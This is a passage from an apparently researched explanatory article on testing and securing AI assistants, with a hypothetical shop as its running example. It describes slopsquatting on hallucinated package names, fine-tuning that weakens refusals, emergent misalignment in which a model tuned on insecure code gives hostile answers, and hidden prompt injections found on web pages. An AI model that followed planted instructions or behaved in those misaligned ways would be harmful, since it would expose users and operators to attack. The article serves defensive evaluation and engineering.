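An application can also ask the model to decline whenever its confidence is below a stated level. Kalai and colleagues tested this by adding the scoring rule, including the penalty for a wrong answer, to each question. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, while the other two models gained less.

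The models did poorly under stricter standards. With a three-point penalty for errors, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Without the consistency check, fewer than three quarters of the answers the four models gave at this penalty were right. All four had negative average scores and would have scored better by declining every question. Their average scores were also negative with a nine-point penalty.

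An instruction in the system prompt such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" therefore does not guarantee 90% accuracy. To reach that level, a developer has to run a few hundred real customer questions, check the answers by hand, and adjust the cutoff until the error rate among the answers given is low enough. Any report of that error rate should include the share of questions answered, because an assistant can avoid all errors by declining every question. The cutoff should also depend on how serious a wrong answer would be. A wrong answer about headphones leads to one return, but one about whether a battery is safe to charge overnight could do far more harm.

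### A valid format with a false value

Many applications make the model fill in a form so that other software can read the result. The shop might require every answer about returns to include a field for the number of days, and ordinary code might reject anything but a whole number from 1 to 365. A false answer of 60 would pass this check and reach the customer, because the check only ensures that the next program receives a whole number in that range.

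A stricter format helps only if the rule contains the fact, as it would if the code accepted only the number on the current policy page. The shop has no such number for the headphones.

A badly designed form may encourage guessing. If the field for "works with this television" accepts only "yes" or "no", the model cannot express doubt, and it is in the same position as a student taking an exam that gives no credit for "I don't know". The developers should add a third value, "unknown", and have the code pass questions with that answer to staff.

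### Comparing an answer with a source

To check free text against sources, an application typically splits a reply into separate claims, finds a passage for each claim in a trusted collection, and has a model decide whether the passage supports the claim. Unlike with birthdays, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make false statements about a document it has been given, because software that can compare the reply with the document can discard bad replies. They note that models still make such statements, even when told to use only the document.

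Their argument assumes a reliable comparison, but each step leading to it can fail. The search may return last year's policy, or the rule for furniture when the customer bought headphones. It may also return nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to guess will still guess when a search fails. Even a relevant passage may be inconclusive. A product page that lists a 3.5 mm plug supports "these headphones have a 3.5 mm plug", but it doesn't establish "they work with your television", which also depends on the television.

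Law is the best-known testing ground for such systems because judges have fined lawyers for citing cases that a model invented. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve and cite documents. The tools still gave some false answers, and some answers cited a real case that did not support the statement attached to it. A hurried lawyer might accept those answers, and a check that only confirms that the cited case exists would pass them.

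The judge in the last step is usually another language model. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models questions about his own life, where he could recognise every error, and then had models look for the known false statements. Leading models reached an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged statements that are false) with recall (the share of false statements that are flagged). A judge with 93% on both would have that score and would miss 7 of every 100 false statements.

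The test covers only one man's biography, and the score would be different in the shop. Precision falls when false statements are rare, as it does for filters when attacks are rare.

### Package names that do not exist

In most of these cases the harm comes when a person believes a false statement, but software can also act on one directly. Programmers use packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A single command downloads and installs a package by name. Suppose one of the shop's programmers asks a coding assistant for a script that prints return labels, and the assistant's code requires a package that nobody has published.

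Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that invented package names are typically valid syntax, so the mistake only appears when someone installs or runs the code. Usually the installation fails and the programmer loses a minute. But anyone with an email address can register an unclaimed name on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's machine. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

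In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often language models name software packages that do not exist. They gave 16 models two sets of programming questions, one from the forum Stack Overflow and one written by a language model, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

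An attacker needs invented package names that the model will produce again, and many do recur. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name came back every time. A second sample from the same model will not expose errors that repeat like this.

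Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist at the time. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had the second-highest rate at 4.8%, but the wide gap between open and commercial models in 2024 was gone. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of all five.

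The improvement on 2024's commercial average of 5.2% is smaller than it looks, because Churilov also counted invented packages more accurately. Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it, as with the image package Pillow, which appears in code as "PIL". Earlier versions of the study counted some of these correct references as inventions, which gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1% for the same answers. Djire and colleagues found that earlier methods also miscounted modules that come with the programming language as inventions. This raised the rate for Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points, but Churilov checked his own data for this error and found none.

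### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

The obvious defence is to look up each name in the registry. Ordinary code can do this in a fraction of a second, and it catches every name that nobody has registered. But a name is dangerous only once an attacker has registered it, and by then the lookup no longer catches it.

Attackers seem to have taken few of the invented names so far. Of the 2,282 names invented by the five models Churilov tested, 25 had owners about six months later. At least one had carried malware. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who took the names to keep them from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware until the registries removed it. About 1% in six months is a low rate, but attackers choose which names to take, and a popular one can harm users for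 as long as models keep suggesting it.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector with a second layer for package names that exist. They tested it on 300 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The detector flagged 179 of 823 package names, and about half of those flagged (90) were already on PyPI. They present this as their most surprising result, but it probably overstates the danger, because 36 of the 90 flags were for "pil", and code that refers to PIL is usually correct and just needs Pillow. The risk there comes from a person or program installing whatever name appears in the code.

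The second layer scores each package on ten features, but two of them, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, provide 82% of its signal. An attacker can add a link and a second maintainer in a few minutes, so this layer can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

When Llama 3.1 8B kept producing flagged names, Raj and Sahu passed the request to a larger model from the same family, which solved only 14 of 85 such cases. They recommend a fallback from a different family but did not test one. The recommendation is sensible because related models may share errors. Some of the repeated failures may be false alarms by the detector.

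Djire and colleagues tested seven defences on eight small open models in four programming languages. Retrieval, which gives the model information from the package registry before it answers, lowered the share of invented package names in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. When the researchers put made-up package names into the prompts, the share of invented names rose by as much as 45 percentage points, and in Ruby it reached 81% to 95%. A programmer who pastes in a web page that recommends a made-up package gives the model much the same kind of prompt, so unchecked input can make false output more likely.

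The same study also scored the defences on usefulness, because a model can avoid making things up by recommending nothing. Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, had the best average balance between being useful and not inventing things. Retrieval, and having the model review and revise its own answer, did better against the hostile prompts.

*PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names earlier, while the model is writing them. This can prevent an invented name from appearing at all, but the check's reliability depends on its list of acceptable names. A list of everything on PyPI would include packages that attackers had recently uploaded.

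The shop's developers can keep a shorter list, containing only the packages and versions that someone on the team has approved, and have ordinary code refuse to install anything else, whoever or whatever suggested it. The code then checks whether a package is approved, which it can do exactly, instead of whether it exists. A programmer who needs a new package has to wait for a colleague to look at it. This should not happen often in everyday work, since in Raj and Sahu's test, none of the 20 data engineering prompts left the model stuck on a flagged name, compared with 73% of the prompts in the most hostile group.

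## Why a fine-tuned model can pass its tests and still fail in use

Checks on a model's answers miss some errors, so the number that reach customers also depends on how often the model makes them. Developers usually estimate that rate by testing the model before release, but a good result can mislead them in several ways, the simplest of which is arithmetic.

### What a clean test can establish

Suppose the shop's assistant answers 3,000 test questions and staff find no fault with any reply. If the assistant fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)^3,000. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000, and smaller when *p* is higher. The test therefore rules out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, *n* clean tests rule out rates above about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

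At 100,000 conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 bad conversations a day. The true number may be much lower, but this test can't show that. To rule out more than one a day, the shop would need to run 300,000 tests without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If the developers wrote 100 questions and had a model reword each one 30 times, they would have 3,000 tests, but the rewordings of a question might succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 3,000 results provide no more evidence than 100 independent results would, and the failure rate could be 3%.

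Customers' questions may also differ from those in the test set. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 test questions concern gifts, and the assistant passes all 60. Its failure rate on gift questions could still be 5%, which hardly matters while they are rare. But if gifts make up 30% of conversations in December, at that rate the assistant would mishandle 1,500 gift conversations a day.

With attackers the calculation fails altogether, because they search for failures instead of asking questions at random.

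### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test normally records only whether a reply was good or bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with a specified bad behaviour. A model picks its words partly by chance, so a question it has handled well a hundred times may still have a small chance of a bad reply. If the researchers specify the exact reply, they can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, even if it is tiny. Otherwise they have to sample many replies.

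Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability (the chance of a bad reply) that only one question in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. If *Q*(100) is 1 in 100 million and *Q*(1,000) is 1 in 10,000, then −log *Q*(*n*), in base 10, has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, *Q*(10,000) is 1 in 100 and *Q*(100,000) is 1 in 10. A test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly look clean, but one question in 100,000 would have at least a 10% chance of a bad reply.

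One study tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The study used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the sampled requests instead of the ten riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

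A shop could use such forecasts to decide whether a test that found no failures was large enough to be reassuring. But someone must first specify the bad behaviour, so the method can't predict a failure nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. The forecasts therefore cover only more questions of the same kind, and would not have helped the shop with its December gifts.

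### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

Before release, the shop fine-tuned the model it had bought, using years of customer chats. The original developer had therefore tested a different model from the one the shop released.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on even ordinary instructions and answers could unintentionally weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on as few as ten deliberately harmful examples could remove most of the protection. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, notes that companies can also fine-tune closed models through a provider's interface, which brings the risks of those models closer to those of open ones.

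The closest experiment to the shop's case is *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, which fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages. On a standard set of harmful requests, the average share of firm refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages contained personal information, as the shop's old chats surely do.

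In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmless data from up to five fields, giving 16 pairings of model and field. The average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests fell in 15 of them. Training on school mathematics lowered the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. Medical data lowered it by 15.7 and 23.8 points in the two models tested, and legal data by 35.9 and 28.4. Code barely changed one model's rate but cut another's from 78.1% to 13.6%, so a developer can't predict the loss from the subject alone.

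In a separate case study, the same researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, while the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A hospital that tested only the model's medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

Even a general safety test may miss failures in a model's specific use. After tuning on 1,035 loan decisions, one model made better decisions, and its refusal rate on a general safety test fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of replies that justified a decision by attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so that test probably had only 24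 prompts, and the model went from two refusals to none. The rise in biased replies, from 16 to 23, is less likely to be due to chance. The untuned model also did poorly on these prompts, so it was already unfit for the job.

### Evidence that fine-tuning sometimes helps

Seth and his co-authors work for the company that makes SafeTune, a tool for repairing such damage. Other groups have found less consistent losses. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study from Canada's National Research Council, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four open models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful replies generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data, then less common. The table compares the study's most accurate models for school mathematics with the two SafeTune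 cases.

| Model and training data | Task score, before and after | Safety measure, before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical consultations | 52.5%, then 50.6% | Refusals: 87.0%, then 57.5% | Seth and colleagues |
| Credit-risk model, loan decisions | 0.341, then 0.524 | General refusals: 91.5%, then 87.5% | Seth and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 45.9%, then 68.5% | Harmful replies: 5.1%, then 6.9% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
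| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 57.7%, then 72.8% | Harmful replies: 27.0%, then 8.5% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |

The Qwen model became both better at mathematics and safer. The credit-risk model's task score also rose, so the task score alone doesn't reliably show whether safety has improved or declined.

Results in medicine are also mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test that uses multi-turn conversations, compared two medical models with the general models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller pair and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall benefit from medical tuning across its pairs of models. The UltraMedical family consistently improved, while three others got worse.

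*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 2,635 requests that breach professional codes. Several specialised models did worst, especially in law and finance. When asked how to leak a client's secrets without getting caught, one legal model suggested ways to stay anonymous. These results are a good reason not to deploy these particular models, but they are weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning, because the study did not compare each specialised model with the model it was fine-tuned from.

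*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. It found large changes in measured safety after harmless fine-tuning, and the same model often improved on one test and got worse on another. Harmless fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, but the original developer's safety results don't reliably show how safe the tuned model is.

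### When the safety test itself is wrong

Safety results disagree partly because the tests differ. In the SafeTune experiments, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of harmful requests in one collection and 22.1% in another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on mathematics, looked safer than the original model on one collection and less safe on another.

They also found that the filter grading the replies raised false alarms. Models that had learned to answer school science questions with a single letter answered unsafe requests the same way, and the filter marked many of these letters as harmful. For Qwen3 4B, the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, although a reply of "B" contains no harmful information. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious fault in an assistant but a different one from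 giving harmful replies.

An early version of *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) showed an apparent collapse in safety caused by a scoring error. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" but did not recognise the curly apostrophe that one model used. It therefore counted refusals as harmful answers, which inflated that model's attack success rate several-fold. After the correction, the rate rose by an average of only 3.3 percentage points across the safety-trained models.

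Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the set-up could also change a fine-tuned model's safety results.

Better judges help, but their errors still matter when failures are rare. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a language model's safety verdicts matched clinicians' verdicts in 88.8% of a sample. That is accurate enough to detect a 30-point fall in refusals, but far too inaccurate to establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because most of the replies it flagged would probably be false alarms, as with filters when attacks are rare. Staff can dismiss false alarms by reading the flagged replies, but they won't see the bad replies that the judge passed.

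### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one narrow subject can change its behaviour on many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the replies contained code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that later work has found rates of up to 50%.

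The bad examples need not be code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

A test of the task a model was fine-tuned on could easily miss damage to its answers on other subjects. Insecure code often runs perfectly, and even a security review of the code would not reveal what the model says about other subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that the damage is uneven across questions, so a short list of general questions may also miss it. They tried different training schedules for one narrow task and found none that taught the model the task as well while clearly avoiding the damage.

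For the shop, this is less worrying than the loss of refusals, because most of its old chats are presumably honest. Chats in which staff misled customers to make a sale would be more like the data in these experiments, so the developers should remove them before training.

### Teaching a model new facts

Companies also fine-tune models to teach them facts, such as the specifications of new products. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples whose answers the model did not already know. The model learned those examples more slowly than the others, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them.

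*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates the effect of new facts from the effect of fine-tuning itself. In the first one or two passes through the data, a model learned the format of the questions and reached 93% accuracy on known facts kept out of the training. As it began to learn the new facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the training without new facts, accuracy stayed level.

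If a shop fine-tuned its model on 500 new products and tested it only on those products, the score would rise even as the model became less accurate about facts it used to know. The developers would see the loss only if they also tested it on older products. Mixing known facts into the training data helps only partly, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Keeping product facts in a database for the application to retrieve is usually simpler, and it lets staff correct a specification without retraining the model.

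### Repairs

Several methods restore refusals by editing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The simplest takes the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of the same model without that training, and adds a fraction of it to the fine-tuned model's weights. In the SafeTune medical case, adding a fraction of 0.2 raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%. Adding the full difference cut refusals to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing on questions with four options. A method that decides how much to restore in each layer also raised refusals to 72.0%, kept the exam score at 53.1%, and took 4.3 seconds. The original model had refused 87.0%, so more than half of the lost refusals did not come back with either method.

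Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, work with a "refusal direction". They record a model's internal numbers while it reads harmful and harmless requests, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. In a preliminary test they used the original model's direction *r* to change a layer's weights *W* in the fine-tuned model:

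*W*′ = *W* + α *r r*ᵀ *W*

If the layer's output was *h*, it becomes *h* + α(*r*ᵀ*h*)*r*. The edit therefore strengthens whatever part of the output already points towards refusal.

They tried the repair on a medical version of Llama 2. Before the repair, this model complied with none of 100 direct harmful requests, but an automated search for adversarial text succeeded 31% of the time. The repair reduced that to 4%, although success with one other attack rose slightly, from 1.4% to 2.8%. A developer who had run only the direct requests would have concluded from the rule of three that the failure rate was at most 3%. That was true for direct requests, but the automated search succeeded about ten times as often. The table of results leaves out the model's rate before medical tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the 31% the tuning caused.

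Other repairs reduce the benefit of tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which trims weight changes that stray from the direction of the original safety training. It made both Llama models safer in most cases but less accurate, and the smaller one lost about nine points on science questions. On the same questions, it made Qwen3 8B less accurate and less safe.

Paramkusham tried three remedies on models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters, and none reduced harmful answers in the safety-trained ones. Mixing safety examples into the training data raised the attack success rate by 9.6 points on average. These models had lost little safety beforehand, so there was less to repair than in the SafeTune cases.

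A repair can also look successful on one measure but not on another. Researchers trained Llama on risky financial advice, then steered it towards honesty by adjusting its internal numbers as it wrote. With one version of this method, it scored 79.4% on an honesty test, well above the original model's 56.3%, but 24.2% of its answers to general questions were still misaligned.

### Tests without people

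Nearly all these tests give a question directly to the model and grade its reply. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what happens when members of the public question the model themselves. They gave 1,298 people short medical cases from a set of ten and asked them what the condition might be and what care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

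When given the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. They often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several the model offered. Simulations in which another language model played the patient did not predict these failures, so a developer can't avoid the problem by simulating users.

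The result comes from older models and people acting out a case, and real patients might describe their own symptoms more fully. It still shows that a medical exam score can be a poor measure of the advice people take away. The shop has a mild version of the same problem. A test question gives the exact models of the headphones and the television, but a customer writes "will these work with my telly", and the right reply is to ask which television they have.

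### The same question in other words

The way a user words the same facts can change a model's advice. Bean and colleagues describe two people who reported very similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Fine-tuning can make a model more sensitive to changes in its input. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3 8B with a medically tuned version of it. The researchers added irrelevant details, emotional language and contradictory information to medical cases, and the tuned version did worse on all six measures. Some differences are small. For example, contradictions changed the tuned model's answer in 12 cases that the best model got right, compared with 8 for the original.

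Fine-tuning can also affect a model's safety differently depending on the language of the question. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned three families of models on harmless data in nine languages. In some combinations of training and test language, the models complied with four times as many harmful requests as before, and general ability scores did not reflect the change. If the shop trains its model on English chats but sells in Poland, it needs to test the model in Polish.

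Jones and colleagues used 100,000 requests per substance, mostly different ways of asking for the same information, and the chance of a harmful reply varied enormously between them. Testing one wording per question therefore gives a developer a poor idea of the worst case. Testing 30 wordings gives a better idea, as long as the developer doesn't count them as 30 independent questions when applying the rule of three.

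### What better testing would catch

The right tests could reveal most of this damage. The medical Llama model's loss of refusals showed up on a public set of harmful requests, and the loan model's bias showed up on about two dozen prompts written for its job. When training on new facts makes a model less accurate, testers can detect the loss by asking about old facts. These tests cost little compared with training a model. A developer who runs them before and after fine-tuning, with the same wordings and the same judge, can see large changes without knowing the exact failure rate.

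The shop's test set should include harmful requests, questions about old products and policies, and attempts to obtain other customers' details, with several wordings of each in every language the shop uses. It should also include harmless requests, as tests of filters do, and ordinary tasks, because one of the repairs that Seth and colleagues tested cut a model's score on school mathematics to zero. Staff should read some of the replies too, because the curly apostrophe and the single-letter answers would have been obvious to a human reader.

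Better tests still cover only the failures that somebody thought to look for. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had done well in its tests. Safeguards that hold for single questions can also weaken in long conversations.

A gradual release can catch some of the remaining failures. If the shop lets 1% of its customers use the new assistant, it gets 1,000 real conversations a day, and staff can read 3,000 in three days. If they find no failures, the bound on the failure rate is again 1 in 1,000, but now it applies to real customers asking in their own words. The bound still doesn't cover December or an attacker who waits for the full release, so the shop needs to keep sampling conversations afterwards and repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the model or its supplier replaces it.

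## Scans of deployed applications and records of incidents

Reading a sample of its own conversations won't show the shop how often or in what ways other companies' assistants fail. Researchers have studied this by examining many applications at once and searching the web for planted instructions. Others collect and count incident reports.

### When software runs what the model wrote

Many of the flaws these studies found are long-known ones that a model's output can trigger. OWASP groups them under improper output handling and notes that anyone who can use the prompt to steer the output gains indirect access to whatever receives it.

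Some characters in a web page's text act as commands. A "less than" sign, for example, starts markup, which can contain a script. Suppose the model copies a script from a stranger's order note into its reply, and the shop's page inserts that reply unchanged. The customer's browser runs the script with the customer's login, so the script can read the account page or change the delivery address. Programmers call this cross-site scripting. Encoding prevents it by replacing each special character with a code that the browser only displays, so the customer sees the script as text and it doesn't run. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw of this kind in LoLLMs-WebUI, a chatbot interface that displayed replies without encoding them.

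The shop's managers might have a second assistant that answers questions such as "Which products came back most often in March?" The developers can't prepare a parameterised query for every question, so the model writes the whole query. If text the model reads leads it to write a command that deletes a table, the database runs the command. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, had a component that passed model-written queries to a database without checking them, and attackers could use it to copy or change data.

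The shop can fix this by restricting what any query can do. It can give the managers' assistant a read-only account on a copy of the sales records that leaves out customers' names. The model may still write a query that counts exchanges as returns, but it can't delete anything or reveal who bought what.

In some applications the model writes a program and the server runs it, for example to draw a chart. LlamaIndex, another toolkit, passed the model's text to a Python function that executes whatever it receives. If a developer used this feature in a website or a Slack bot, an outsider could run their own code on the server. Inspecting each program beforehand is limited by the undecidability that Amer and colleagues described, so the usual fix is to isolate the program in a separate environment that has no passwords, no network connection and no files except the data for the task. MITRE likewise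 recommends running model output in an unprivileged space, according to GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public database of software flaws. Isolation protects only the server, so the application must still encode the program's output before a browser displays it.

### Searching applications for flaws

In 2023 Yi Liu, Gelei Deng and colleagues tried prompt injection on 36 commercial applications and succeeded on 31 (*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*). That year Rodrigo Pedro and colleagues showed that attackers could make applications built with LangChain run harmful database queries. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Tong Liu, Zizhuang Deng and colleagues searched the code of several toolkits for places where model output could run as a program. They then attacked 51 applications that seemed exposed and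 succeeded on 17.

The 86% and 33% shares don't show how common such flaws are now. Models and toolkits have changed since, and the researchers included the 51 applications because they already suspected them.

Wang and colleagues took a broader approach and studied published flaws. They chose 567 actively maintained open-source projects used to build or run language model systems, and collected reports of flaws in them from public databases, security companies and huntr, a site that rewards people for reporting flaws. After removing duplicates, irrelevant reports and anything older than ChatGPT, they read 597 reports by hand and kept 529, covering 77 projects.

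Most of these flaws, 431 of the 529, could have occurred in any software. The largest group let a user reach files outside the folder they were supposed to stay in. Another 24 flaws, or 4.5%, arose because a program trusted a model's output:

| What the model's output could do | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Run code or commands | 11 |
| Alter a database query | 5 |
| Read or change files | 4 |
| Run a script in a browser | 3 |
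| Make the server send a request for the attacker | 1 |

The 4.5% is a share of published flaws in popular open-source software, so it can't be used to estimate the share of applications with an output flaw. Because about two thirds of the 529 reports came from huntr, the totals depend on where its users chose to look. A private application like the shop's assistant would not appear in the data, however badly it handled output.

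In the same study, Wang and colleagues scanned the public internet, found 63,243 services that used well-known language model software, and matched their versions to published flaws. In 28,870 of them, or 45.6%, the software had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. The share varied greatly between projects, with 76% for Open WebUI, a chat interface, and 9% for Gradio, a tool for building demonstrations.

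The scan behind the 45.6% figure counted known flaws of every kind, most of them ordinary software flaws, so the figure is not the share of applications that fail to check a model's output. It mainly shows how many operators had not installed updates. For the shop, updating its toolkits is therefore at least as urgent as improving its filters.

### Planted instructions on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched for actual attacks in 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The search used 3,963 phrases typical of injections and returned 27,860 matches, which the researchers checked by reading samples and grouping similar cases. Fewer than half (12,075) were real injections. The rest included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

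The real injections appeared on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million, across 285 of 24.8 million sites. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table groups them by purpose, and some are counted under more than one.

| Purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop an AI system from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
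| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

In the Common Crawl data, site owners had written about 81% of the injections on their own sites, often to keep automated visitors from collecting their content. Of the pages that also had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection then. The search also found 48 injections that promoted job candidates, the attack in David C's recruiter example.

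About 87% of the injections were invisible to people. Some were in technical headers that browsers don't display, and others were in tiny text or text the same colour as the background. A person who opens a page to check what an assistant read will usually see nothing wrong.

To test whether these injections work, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise 100 of the pages, each in four forms. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, 3.9%, when the researchers stripped the page's markup to leave plain text. It was 1.1% when the model received the markup or a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% when it received the server's full response. Small models followed injections most often, in 8% of plain-text runs.

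Plain text is riskier because stripping the markup keeps hidden sentences but removes the signs that they were hidden. The low rates for markup and the full response are less reassuring than they look, since between a fifth and a quarter of those runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

Before passing a web page to a model, an application should delete any text that a person viewing the page could not see. Ordinary code can do most of this input validation, because it depends on how the page displays the text, not on what the text means. It does not protect against instructions in visible text.

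Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl, using phrase matching, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a few commands meant to delete a user's files. Attempts to steal data were few and crude, and Google saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

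Both searches give minimum figures. Common Crawl doesn't include emails or pages behind a login, and it has little from social media. A site can also show an injection only to the AI system it wants to attack. No such search can reach the shop's order notes, where a stranger would attack its assistant.

### OWASP's count of incidents

For its 2026 list of the ten main risks to language model applications, OWASP (2026) compared practitioners' opinions with records of incidents for the first time. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by risk. In the final ranking, a vote by practitioners counted for three quarters and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want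 one year of noisy data to override the judgment of hundreds of people.

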